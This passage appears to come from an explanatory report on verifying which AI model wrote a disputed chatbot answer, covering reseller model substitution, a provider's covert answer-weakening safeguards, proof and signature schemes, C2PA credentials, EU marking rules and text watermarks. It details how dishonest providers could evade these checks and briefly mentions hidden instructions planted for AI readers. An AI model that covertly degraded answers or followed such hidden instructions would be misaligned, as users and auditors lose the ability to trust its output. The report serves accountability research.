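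A dishonest provider could use an extracted key to run a cheap model while its receipts named an expensive one, or to produce a receipt for a safe answer it never sent. It could also deny a genuine receipt by suggesting that the woman had forged it with her own server. That accusation would be implausible against a stroke patient, but less so against a competitor or a well-funded campaign. The rule that checkers should reject out-of-date machines doesn't help, because the attack worked on updated ones. Tsyrulnikov's draft, from the following July, assumes that the hardware works and defines no way to withdraw trust from a compromised machine.

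The risk is smaller if the provider rents its servers from an independent cloud company, because the provider would need someone at that company to attach the device. A provider that runs its models in its own data centres doesn't have this safeguard. It could instead let outsiders inspect the machines, or use cryptographic proofs that don't need trusted hardware, which Anthropic and others are developing.

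## Checking which model produced the answer

The model name at the top of the woman's transcript may be wrong even if the provider sent every word below it. That could matter to both sides, because if the advice to stop the blood thinner came from a cheaper substitute, tests of the named model may never reproduce it, and the company that made the named model may have had nothing to do with it.

### Resellers that sell one model as another

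Some services resell access to well-known models through their own accounts without documenting where they send the questions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls them shadow APIs. Many customers are researchers in countries such as China, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell. Zhang and colleagues searched the code behind research papers and found 17 such services in 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services, and four had closed by the time of writing.

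Tests between September and December 2025 compared eight models on each of three popular reseller services with the official APIs. The widest gap was on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Gemini-2.5-flash got 83.82% right through Google and about 37% through the resellers, a difference of up to 47.21 percentage points. One question concerned a woman in labour who was bleeding heavily and asked to be moved to another hospital. The official model answered correctly in all three runs, and all three resellers' versions were wrong every time.

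To identify the models, the team used LLMmap, a program that asks a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the closest answers. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest model was not the one advertised.

| Advertised model | Service A | Service E | Service H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Match | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Match |
| GPT-5-mini | Match | Match | GPT-5 |
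| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Match |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Match | Match | Match |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | Match | Match | Match |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier DeepSeek-V3 | Match | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Match | DeepSeek-Chat |

Gemini-2.5-flash, whose performance dropped sharply on the medical questions, passed the identity check on all three services. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model but switched off or shortened its reasoning to save money, so a correct model name doesn't guarantee the usual quality.

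Some of the mismatches are also odd. A reseller has no obvious reason to supply GPT-5 to someone who paid for GPT-5-mini, so LLMmap may sometimes confuse closely related models. The two endpoints that resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics, which is implausible for a model that size. LLMmap can only identify models in its own collection, so the real substitute may have been a model outside it. In a trial on six endpoints that the team set up itself, LLMmap wrongly flagged endpoints serving the advertised model 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. At that false-flag rate, fewer than one of the 24 endpoints would be wrongly flagged on average, although the trial covered only three kinds of substitution.

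Price did not predict how much accuracy a customer lost. Service H, for example, charged 9% more than OpenAI for a "GPT-4o-mini" that resembled Qwen2.5-7B. A health app that bought its answers from such a service could unknowingly record the wrong model name.

### Safeguards that users couldn't see

In June 2026 the dispute was about an official service. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with a system card, a document about the model's abilities and safety. According to a passage preserved in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the company would weaken the model's answers to requests for help building frontier language models, and these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". The same model would still answer, but Anthropic might rewrite the prompt, adjust the weights slightly, or add steering vectors, which are numbers that push a model's internal activity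 in a chosen direction. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to the rest of the passage, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Researchers objected within hours. Goldman quotes Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, who called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic soon apologised and changed it. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's statement. In it, Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them for weaknesses. Invisible ones had let it release the model quickly with few false alarms, it said, but "that was the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and users would see a notice every time.

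Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists the change in a changelog dated 11 June, but the new description replaced the old one. Readers who want the original wording now depend on copies other people made.

Before the change, a transcript headed "Claude Fable 5" would have named the right model even if Anthropic had deliberately weakened the answer. Since the change, Opus 4.8 may have written the answer, and anyone who copies the text without the notice will attribute it to Fable 5. The public learned about the hidden safeguards because Anthropic disclosed them. Outside testers would probably have missed them, since they affected about one request in 3,300, all on one specialised subject.

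### Comparing many answers

Statistical tests look for differences between a service and a reference copy of the model it claims to run. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied several, including model equality testing. For this test, the tester sends the same prompts to both and calculates how similar the answers are on average:

```
difference = similarity within the reference's answers
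           + similarity within the service's answers
           - 2 × similarity between the two sets
```

Suppose the prompt asks for a colour. The reference replies "blue" 80% of the time and "green" 20%, while the service gives each answer half the time. If two identical answers score 1 and two different ones score 0, the result is:

```
within the reference:  0.8² + 0.2²             = 0.68
within the service:    0.5² + 0.5²             = 0.50
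between the two:       0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5   = 0.50

difference = 0.68 + 0.50 - 2 × 0.50 = 0.18
```

Two copies of the same model would give a difference of 0, apart from chance. For longer answers, Cai and colleagues count the positions where two answers have the same token. To allow for chance, the tester pools the two sets of answers, splits them at random into two groups many times, and checks whether the real difference is larger than nearly all the differences between the random groups.

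Equality testing works best when the substitute is very different from the real model and answers every question. Providers often quantise a model, storing its weights with less precision to save memory. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell text by original models from text by quantised copies, but the classifiers were right only about half the time, no better than chance. Equality testing did better on a model with 70 billion parameters, but when the quantised copy wrote only 20% of the answers, the test flagged the service no more often than it would an honest one. A dishonest service could also recognise popular test questions and send only those to the real model. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, equality testing missed about 19% of substitutions.

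Asking the model for its name is less reliable still, because the operator can put "You are LLaMA" in the system prompt.

All these tests need a trustworthy reference. For an open-weight model, testers can download and run the model themselves. For a closed model, the only reference is the company's own API, so testers can catch a reseller that substitutes another model for GPT-5 but can't show that OpenAI itself has done so. Testers who saved earlier answers could detect that the official service had changed, but not why.

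A single transcript gives a tester much less evidence. In the example, the answer "blue" is only 1.6 times as likely to come from the reference as from the service. A long answer contains more clues. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers distinguished different companies' models with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in the same series with about 80%. But such a classifier can only choose among the models it was trained on. And if the woman changed "keep taking" to "stop taking" in a genuine answer, the style would still match the named model.

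### Recomputing the answer

A checker who has the model can run it, which is a better test than comparing styles. A language model writes one token at a time, calculating a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each position. The software picks one using random numbers, which it can generate from a starting value called a seed. Someone with the weights, the full context and the seed can repeat the calculation and see whether the same tokens come out. The checker can run the finished text through the model in one pass, which is faster than generating it again.

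The two runs may not agree exactly, because chips round numbers differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they process together. If two tokens are almost equally likely, an honest rerun can pick the other one. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, describes two methods that allow for this:

- TOPLOC stores a short code derived from the model's internal values, 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The checker runs the text through the model and compares the values, with some tolerance for rounding. An answer of 320 tokens needs about 2.6 KB.
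- DiFR uses the same seed for both runs or compares compressed internal values. It distinguished a model quantised to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly.

Suppose the health app had run an openly available model and saved the seed. If the woman had changed "keep" to "stop", the newspaper's rerun would produce "keep" at that position. Without the seed, the newspaper could only see that the model gave "stop" a probability of, say, 1%, which could mean either that she forged the word or that the model happened to pick an unlikely one. Even if the rerun matched her record exactly, that wouldn't prove that the app sent the answer, because anyone can download the same model and try seeds until it writes "stop".

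Outsiders don't have a closed model's weights or the full context, and they usually don't have the seed. The provider could rerun the conversation or let a court's expert do it, but only if it still had the exact weights, hidden prompts and random numbers from 3 March.

### The ellipse signature

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2026) describes a way to identify a model without rerunning it. Almost all language models end with the same two steps. The first scales a list of internal numbers to a fixed length, so every possible result lies on a sphere. The second stretches and rotates the sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse whose shape depends on the model's weights. The software then converts each point on the ellipse into probabilities for the next token, and a checker can reverse that conversion.

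A flat version shows the idea. Suppose model A stretches a circle of radius 1 by 3 horizontally and by 2 vertically, while model B does the opposite. To test the point (1.8, 1.6), the checker undoes each model's stretching and sees whether the result lies on the circle:

```
model A:  (1.8 / 3)² + (1.6 / 2)² = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.00   (on the ellipse)
model B:  (1.8 / 2)² + (1.6 / 3)² = 0.81 + 0.28 = 1.09   (off the ellipse)
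```

Finlayson and colleagues tried this with four open models and an earlier training version of one of them. The model that produced an output was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. The checker needs the weights of the final layer and the probabilities of all candidate tokens at one position, but not the question or the rest of the model.

A transcript doesn't contain those probabilities. The word "stop" shows which token the software picked, but not the probability the model gave to it or to any of the thousands of alternatives, and every model can produce that word. Most users couldn't have saved the full list either. According to Cai and colleagues, in March 2025 OpenAI's API returned at most 20 probabilities per token and Anthropic's returned none. Finlayson and colleagues note that a developer can work out the rest on OpenAI's API by adjusting a setting that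 favours chosen tokens, but that takes many extra requests.

The signature is hard to forge without the final layer. The time needed to work out the ellipse from a model's outputs grows with the sixth power of the length of the internal list. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipse of a tiny model with a list of 64 numbers. A list of 4,096 would take about 70 billion times as much computation, though they can't rule out a faster method. Anyone who knows the ellipse can forge the signature as well as check it, so a provider couldn't publish its ellipse without making the signature worthless. Outsiders would have to rely on someone who had been given the ellipse in confidence to check the signature for them. Because the check doesn't involve the question, someone could also attach a genuine set of probabilities to an invented conversation.

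### How FlashProve-Next proves an answer

A zero-knowledge proof would let a provider show that it computed an answer the way it claims, without revealing the weights or the hidden prompts. Earlier systems, including Anthropic's FlashProve, prove the calculation for a simplified copy of the model that uses whole numbers. Song notes that real services use rounded decimals, so the copy and the real model can disagree in long answers. An honest provider may then be unable to produce a proof. FlashProve also takes roughly 71 to 93 times as long on each GPU as the ordinary service takes to read the prompt.

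Song's FlashProve-Next, published in November 2026, leaves the service's arithmetic as it is and checks random parts of it afterwards:

1. The provider publishes an identifier, `model_id`, once. It is a commitment to the weights, the number formats, the hidden prompts, the rule for picking tokens, and a secret key that generates the random numbers.
2. The user's software sends a nonce with the question. The model answers normally while the server records its intermediate results.
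3. The provider commits to those results. A hash that covers this commitment, the question and the answer then decides which parts to check.
4. The proof shows that each selected calculation is correct within the rounding error allowed for the hardware, and that each selected token follows the committed rule.

Anyone with the identifier, the question, the answer and the proof can check the result on an ordinary computer.

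By default there are 315 checks: 105 on the calculations for reading the prompt, 105 on those for writing the answer, and 105 on the choice of tokens. If at least half of any group is wrong, each check in that group has at most a 1 in 2 chance of missing the problem, so all 105 miss it with a probability of at most 2^-105. A dishonest provider could start again with a new commitment whenever the hash selected a bad part. The design allows for 2^64 attempts:

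```
2^64 × 2^-105 = 2^-41, or about 1 in 2 trillion
```

Song tested a complete proof on Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with about 0.6 billion parameters. Proving one answer took 450 seconds on a professional GPU and produced an 8 MB proof, which took about 11 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. This test used a variant with 153 checks, in which the client or an auditor supplies a random number after the answer is finished. Including preparation, the proof took about 103 times as long as writing the answer. In a smaller trial with 12 checks, the verifier accepted the honest proof and rejected all 13 dishonest ones, including ones for runs with quantised weights, skipped layers or an altered system prompt.

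Because proofs take so much computation, Song suggests proving about 1% of answers, chosen after the provider has committed to them. The woman's answer would therefore probably have no proof. The large companies' models are also far bigger than the one tested.

A system like this would have made Anthropic's hidden safeguards harder to add quietly. If the company had altered prompts or weights for certain requests without including those changes in the `model_id`, it could not have produced valid proofs for most of those answers. But if it had committed in advance to its rule for making the changes, the proofs would have passed without the public knowing the rule.

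### One changed word

Song acknowledges that, at the default settings, the mathematical guarantee doesn't rule out a provider replacing just under half the tokens in every answer and still being accepted. In practice, an answer with 49% false tokens would almost certainly fail, because the proof fails if any of the 105 selected tokens is false. But the woman disputes only one word, and a change that small could go undetected if it fell outside the selected tokens.

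Suppose the model was about to write "stop", and the provider replaced that token with "keep" and let the model continue from there. In an answer of 300 tokens, only one breaks the rule. The chance that 105 random selections all miss it is:

```
(1 - 1/300)^105 ≈ 0.70
```

The false answer would therefore pass about 70% of the time, and the provider could try again if it failed. One of Song's stricter settings lowers the threshold from half to a tenth. This requires 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much work, but the 691 checks on tokens would still miss the changed word about one time in ten.

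FlashProve-Next is meant to catch providers that save money by using a cheaper model or skipping part of the work. It deliberately leaves out one-word changes to an answer, because they save the provider nothing. That is reasonable for a customer worried about being overcharged, but it omits the kind of cheating that matters most to a patient suing over one word.

The provider could rerun the question with new random numbers until the model wrote a safe answer, then prove that answer without changing a word. Every token would follow the rule. Song also lists this among the things the system doesn't prevent.

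### Which answer the woman received

A valid proof shows that the provider has a calculation leading from this question to this answer. It doesn't show that the provider sent the answer to a particular person on a particular day. The public data include the question, the answer, a session identifier, and random numbers from both sides, but not the user's name or the time.

If the woman had saved a proof of the answer telling her to stop, it would be strong evidence that the provider's model wrote those words, since making the proof requires the weights and the secret key. But the proof could still have come from another patient's conversation.

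If the provider produced the proof after her stroke, it would be much weaker. The provider already has the nonce her software sent in March. In April it could give the model the same question and nonce, get the answer "keep taking", and prove that the model gave that answer. Both proofs would be valid, and neither would show which answer appeared on her screen.

The variant with outside randomness partly solves the problem. When the answer ends, the server sends a hash of its record, before anyone knows which parts the proof will check. If the woman's software saved and timestamped that hash on 3 March, a proof made in April for a different answer would not match it. The provider would also have to sign the hash when sending it, or it could claim that she had made the hash up.

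## Content credentials (C2PA) on text

Companies already attach signed information to many of the images that their AI systems produce. They usually use a content credential, or C2PA manifest, which accompanies a file and records where it came from and how it has changed. The format is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a standards group that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. The standard now covers text as well, and since August 2026 European law has required AI companies to mark what their systems produce, but neither development does much to settle a dispute over a chat.

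### The parts of a manifest

C2PA (2025) divides a manifest into three components. Assertions are statements about the file. The claim ties the assertions together, and the claim signature covers the claim. If the provider attached a manifest to its answer about the blood thinner, the contents might look like this:

```
assertions
  actions:        created, by an AI system
  hard binding:   SHA-256 of the answer's text
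  input:          the question the user typed
claim
  hash of each assertion
  name of the program that made the manifest
claim signature
  provider's signature on the claim
  provider's certificate
  timestamp from an independent authority
```

The standard defines 20 types of assertion and allows custom ones, but only two are required. The actions assertion lists what the signer says happened to the file, such as "created" or "edited". The hard binding, usually a hash, ties the manifest to the file.

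A checking program recomputes the hashes and verifies the signature, much as for AEX, so it would detect a changed word in the answer or a genuine manifest attached to an invented answer.

A manifest can also list "ingredients", the material that went into the file. C2PA's example of an input ingredient is the prompt given to an AI system. When someone edits a signed file with a program that supports the standard, the program can add a new manifest that lists the old version as an ingredient. But C2PA acknowledges that these histories may be incomplete, because some editing programs don't update the manifest. Another program can then add a valid signature to the altered file, so the newspaper has to check which version the provider signed.

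### Whose signature counts

Anyone can generate a key, write a manifest that names a famous chatbot and sign it. Validation programs therefore check whether the signer's certificate comes from a certificate authority on the C2PA Trust List. The list works like a web browser's list of trusted authorities, but C2PA maintains it and admits authorities that follow its rules. The certificate also records how well the signing product protects its keys and data, as assessed before the authority issued it.

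A second list covers timestamping authorities. As with llm_sign, a signature needs a timestamp to stay valid after the signer's certificate expires. Someone can add the timestamp to a manifest after signing, but only before the certificate expires.

The trust list helps establish who signed but not whether the signer told the truth. C2PA cautions that a valid credential involves no "value judgments" on whether the recorded history is "true". A health app with a certificate from a listed authority could sign a manifest stating that a particular company's model wrote the answer. The newspaper would have only the app's word for that, so it would still need to check who signed.

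A trusted device can sign a false statement. In September 2025, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way to make Nikon's Z6III camera do this without stealing a key or breaking the cryptography. The camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture, accepted an image without content credentials as one of the exposures, and the camera signed the result as its own photograph. Nikon suspended its content credentials service and revoked the certificates it had issued. The revocation also deprived honest photographers of their proof, because the same flawed system had signed their pictures.

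A chat service could make a similar mistake. Suppose the woman types a false transcript, uploads it and asks the chatbot to turn it into a PDF. If the service signs every file it exports, her forgery will carry the provider's valid signature. The manifest would reveal this only if it listed her upload as an ingredient and the newspaper checked for that.

### How text carries a manifest

An image file can hold extra data that viewers don't see, but plain text consists only of characters. Earlier guidance from C2PA gave text as an example of a format that can't hold a manifest, and suggested storing the manifest separately. Version 2.4 of the specification defines three ways to attach a manifest to text. Encypher, a company that helped write the text rules and sells signing services, maintains free software for all three.

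| Kind of text | Where the manifest goes |
| --- | --- |
| Plain text | Invisible characters after the last visible one |
| Source code, configuration files, Markdown | A marked block in a comment or at the top of the file, with the manifest or its address |
| Web pages | The page's hidden header, which holds the manifest or a link to it |

The method for plain text stores the manifest as invisible Unicode characters called variation selectors, which normally determine how the preceding character is displayed, for example whether a heart is plain or coloured. Unicode has 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so the software can replace each byte of the manifest with one selector. A 5,000-byte manifest becomes 5,000 invisible characters, which take up about 20 KB, perhaps ten times as much as the answer itself.

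For source code and similar files, Docs.rs' *Crate c2pa_structured_text* gives the fixed markers that surround the block:

```
# -----BEGIN C2PA MANIFEST----- (manifest or its address) -----END C2PA MANIFEST-----
```

A manifest embedded in a file can't contain a hash of the whole file, because adding the hash would change the file. The manifest therefore records which bytes the checking program should skip. If the file holds only the manifest's address, whoever runs the server at that address can delete the manifest. If the provider ran that server, it could remove the woman's evidence without touching her file.

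### What survives copying

The invisible characters are meant to survive copying and pasting, but people handle chat answers in many other ways.

| What happens to the answer | What a checking program finds |
| --- | --- |
| Someone copies all of it | A valid manifest, if no program alters the text on the way |
| Someone copies the beginning | No manifest |
| Someone copies only the end | A manifest that doesn't match the text |
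| Someone retypes it | No manifest |
| A website removes invisible characters | No manifest |
| Someone takes a screenshot | No manifest |

Even a complete copy can fail verification. Chatbots usually write in Markdown, which marks bold words with asterisks, but the web page shows bold type instead. If the provider signed the Markdown and the woman copied the displayed text, the hash wouldn't match. Copying the whole conversation causes another problem, because each signed answer would have its own manifest, and Encypher's software reports an error when it finds more than one in a text. She would have to save each answer separately, or the provider would have to sign the conversation as a single document.

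Partial copies are worse because the manifest sits at the end. If the answer was "Stop taking warfarin five days before surgery, if your surgeon agrees", copying only the first three words loses the manifest, while copying only the last four keeps it but makes the check fail. The newspaper can't tell from that failure whether the woman shortened the answer harmlessly or rewrote it.

Websites have good reason to remove invisible characters, because attackers use them to hide instructions in text that an AI model will read. A screenshot contains only an image of the text. A phone could sign the screenshot, but the signature would show only that the phone captured those pixels. Anyone with a web browser can change the words on a page before taking a screenshot.

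In four of the six cases, a genuine answer ends up with no manifest and looks the same as an invented one. As long as ordinary use removes most manifests, a reader can conclude very little from a missing one.

### What a useful manifest would contain

For the blood-thinner dispute, the manifest would have to cover the question, the earlier turns, the hidden instructions and the exact model version as well as the answer. The format has room for all of this, as input ingredients or custom assertions. A typical label records much less, often little more than that an AI system generated the file. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code for companies that have to mark AI output, reflects the same priorities. For files that can carry signed metadata, it treats the relevant details as follows:

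| Information | Status in the Code |
| --- | --- |
| Whether AI generated or altered the content | Required |
| Time of the signature | Required, if the system has a clock |
| Names of the AI system and its provider | Encouraged |
| Model and version | Optional |
| User's question | No provision |
| Hidden instructions, memory and earlier turns | No provision |

A good reason to leave out the question is that a manifest in invisible characters is copied along with the text. The woman might paste the chatbot's advice into a message to her employer and unknowingly send her question about her illness too. The Code advises signatories to keep privacy-sensitive information out of the metadata unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. Version 2.3 of the specification (C2PA, 2026), published in January, includes rules for redacting assertions, but she would have to know the question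 was there to use them.

A provider could avoid the problem by including only a nonce-protected hash of the question and context. The manifest would then serve much the same purpose as an AEX signature and have the same limits.

### Which EU duties now apply

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets four duties:

1. Providers of chatbots and similar systems must make sure that people know they are dealing with AI.
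2. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable.
3. Organisations that use AI to recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data must tell the people concerned.
4. Organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-written text on matters of public interest, must disclose it. They need not do so for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility.

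All four duties have applied since 2 August 2026, except that the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to meet the second, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Morgan Lewis (2026) says that newer systems had to comply from the start and that the extension did not delay the third and fourth duties. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reported the end of the grace period and gave the maximum fine for unmarked output as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the woman's chat took place in March 2026, the provider had no duty to mark its answer.

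These rules exist so that people don't mistake a machine's work for a person's. A forged transcript causes the opposite mistake, because a person writes the text and passes it off as a machine's. If the forger types it herself, no AI system has produced anything, so there is nothing to mark. The fourth duty wouldn't affect her either. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026), a law firm's account of the Commission's guidelines on Article 50, explains that someone who uses AI privately doesn't count as a "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation or professional using an AI system.

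DLA Piper also explains that a mark doesn't show whether the content is accurate or untouched, and that a missing mark doesn't prove that a person wrote the text. Some chatbot output needs no mark, including source code and reasoning steps that no human is meant to see. William Fry, another law firm, notes that the exemption for code probably doesn't cover explanations the system writes alongside it. So if a chatbot tells a Mac user to paste in a command, the explanation would need a mark but the command probably wouldn't.

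### What the Code asks for

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 June 2026. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with Article 50. Companies that choose another method have to justify it to the national authorities.

Signatories must mark images, audio, video and "containerised" text, such as a PDF or a Word document, with both digitally signed metadata and a watermark, a hidden pattern in the content itself. The Code doesn't name a metadata format, but IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, argues that only C2PA meets the Code's description of the metadata. Signatories may also keep fingerprints or logs of their output, but can't rely on these alone.

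For text in a chat, the Code requires only the watermark, on the grounds that "free-form text cannot transport metadata". C2PA's invisible characters can carry metadata in text, but they disappear so easily that the drafters' decision is sensible. The Code also requires the watermark only from 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, so a short answer telling someone to stop taking a drug could lawfully carry no mark.

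Signatories must forbid users from tampering with metadata, but the Code only encourages online platforms to preserve it. Slaughter and May notes that it is still unclear who would be liable if someone removed the marks from a deepfake and spread it online.

The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories of the provider section, which commits them to watermarking longer chat answers but not to attaching manifests to them. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot do not appear to attach content credentials to ordinary chat text. In August, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic had set out how it would mark Claude's text, and that experts rejected claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

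### Files, detectors and logs

The Code could still help the woman in three ways, although its drafters had a different purpose. First, she could ask the chatbot to put its advice in a PDF or Word file, which must carry signed metadata under the Code, although the same words in the chat window need none. This would work much like the "Download" button that the Harvard post proposed, and the signature would make it hard for the provider to deny producing the file. The signature wouldn't show what she had asked for, so the newspaper would need to rule out that she had dictated or uploaded the advice. It might also belong to another company, because the Code lets providers use outside marking services.

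The second is the detector. Signatories must let people check whether their systems produced a given piece of content and, on request, supply the result as a signed file that includes a hash of the content, a timestamp and an identifier for the detector. If the provider denied the woman's transcript but its own detector found the provider's mark in it, the newspaper would have a signed statement that undercut the denial.

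Providers may deny ordinary users access to text detectors, which can give misleading results, but they must give access to verified experts, including journalists and fact-checkers. They must also delete the submitted text immediately after the check, with limited exceptions for technical data such as traffic logs. A provider that replaces its detector must ensure the new one still recognises older marks, so a check should remain possible years later.

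A positive result would show that the text probably came from the provider's system, but it wouldn't show that every word did. The detector looks for a pattern across the whole text, so changing "keep" to "stop" probably wouldn't affect the result. The provider usually runs the detector or chooses who does, and the newspaper can't easily tell whether a negative result was reported honestly.

The third possibility is a log of everything the system writes, which would let the provider look up the disputed sentence word for word. The Code makes these logs optional and limits them to the model's output, excluding the user's questions. Users must also have control over what the provider records and how long it keeps the entries. That protects the woman's privacy, but she could also have the entry deleted before publishing an altered version. If the log did contain the advice, it would support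 her claim that the provider's system wrote it, but the question and the earlier turns would have to come from another source.

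## Watermarks in generated text

A content credential disappears when someone retypes an answer or takes a screenshot, but a watermark survives both because it is a pattern in the choice of words. If the woman with the blood thinner had only a screenshot, a newspaper could type out the text and ask for a watermark test.

### Counting the favoured tokens

Kirchenbauer and colleagues described the basic method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). At many points in an answer, several tokens get similar scores from the model and would do equally well. The watermark uses these open choices:

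1. The software feeds a secret key and the preceding token into a random number generator.
2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a "green" list of favoured tokens and a "red" list of the rest.
3. The software adds a fixed amount to the score of every green token and then picks as usual.

The lists change at every step, so a reader doesn't notice any favourite words. Someone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. Text by a person, or by a model without this watermark, should contain roughly as many as chance predicts. The detector calculates how far the text exceeds that number:

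```
z = (G - g × T) / sqrt(T × g × (1 - g))
```

T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green ones, and g is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The top line is the surplus over chance, and the bottom line is the typical size of a chance variation. Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green, so g is 0.25, and 45% of the tokens in a marked text are green:

| Length of text | Green tokens | Expected by chance | Typical variation | z |
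| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 tokens | 90 | 50 | 6.12 | 6.5 |
| 20 tokens | 9 | 5 | 1.94 | 2.1 |

Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000. The longer text easily exceeds it but the shorter one does not, even though the model favoured green tokens just as strongly in both. With a preference this strong, a text needs more than 75 tokens, or about 55 words, to exceed the threshold.

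Lowering the threshold to 2 would catch the short text but would also flag many unmarked ones. Unmarked text of 20 tokens reaches a z of 2.1 about once in 50 times according to the bell curve behind the formula, but once in 24 according to an exact calculation. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also criticizes this test for producing more false positives than its formula predicts.

"Stop taking warfarin five days before surgery, if your surgeon agrees" is shorter still, and a real model would have little freedom in wording it, because only one drug name is correct. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a strict version of the watermark that allows only green tokens and can be detected in 16 tokens, but it would sometimes forbid the word "warfarin". A watermark that leaves the model free to write sensibly therefore can't be detected in a disputed one-line answer.

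### How SynthID-Text picks a word

Raising the scores of green tokens has a slight effect on what the model writes. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, can avoid this by leaving the model's probabilities alone and changing only the source of randomness used to pick tokens. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look just as random, but someone who knows the digits can recognise the game afterwards.

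Desyatirikov (2026) describes the calculation in *Watermark Claims Under Test*. For each candidate word, the software hashes a secret key, the few preceding tokens and the word, and reduces the result to a 0 or a 1. It then draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities. A candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0, and a coin toss decides a tie. The full method runs several rounds of this tournament, each with its own key.

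Take one round and Anthropic's example, "The weather today was cold and…", and suppose that the model considers "overcast" and "grey" equally likely:

| Value of "overcast" | Value of "grey" | Chance that "overcast" wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 75% |
| 0 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |

The four cases are equally common, so "overcast" wins half the time on average, as it would without a watermark. But the winning word has the value 1 in 62.5% of cases instead of 50%. The detector averages these values over the whole text and checks whether the result is above one half. If only one word fits, as after "Newton's most famous work was called Principia", both candidates are "Mathematica" and the watermark does not raise the average. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the open-source version on two openly available models. On ordinary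 prose the watermark affected quality no more than a change of random seed did, but on computer code the detector did little better than guessing.

The average in the table holds across many keys and contexts. With one fixed key and the same preceding words, "overcast" might consistently win 75% of the time. This matters for the newspaper that sends the woman's question 500 times to measure how often the chatbot gives bad advice. If the provider doesn't change its keys, the watermark could push every attempt towards or away from "stop" at the same point. The measured rate would be right for the watermarked service, at least until the keys changed, but it might not match the underlying model's. Nemecek and colleagues note that a fixed key makes repeated answers to one prompt more alike. Some newer designs try to reduce this effect. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French AI company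 Mistral on 2 December 2026, describes one that keeps several hidden sets of keys and picks one for each request.

### Who marks text and who can test it

By late 2026 the three largest American chatbot companies all had text watermarks, though they applied them differently.

| Company | Text that carries a mark | Who can test text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | No public tool for text |
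| Anthropic | Claude models from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2, worldwide, including through the API | Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers and some businesses, on application |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, under a rollout announced on 5 October 2026; API customers anywhere who switch it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

In *SynthID Detector*, the announcement of its 2025 watermark detection portal, Google invited early testers to upload text as well as images and audio. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes the version now open to everyone as a tool for image, video and audio files, with text no longer listed.

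Anthropic started watermarking text with models released after 2 August 2026 and has since added most older ones. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six of the older models may not mark text reliably when a developer changes the randomness settings. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) pointed out in November that most people had no way to test for the mark.

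OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but withheld it, partly because even a small error rate would wrongly flag many people's writing. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still calls the technology early and seriously limited. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) explains that OpenAI's current method, textGrain, combines the green list with an approach that leaves the model's probabilities intact. The watermark is harder to detect because keeping answers varied weakens the signal.

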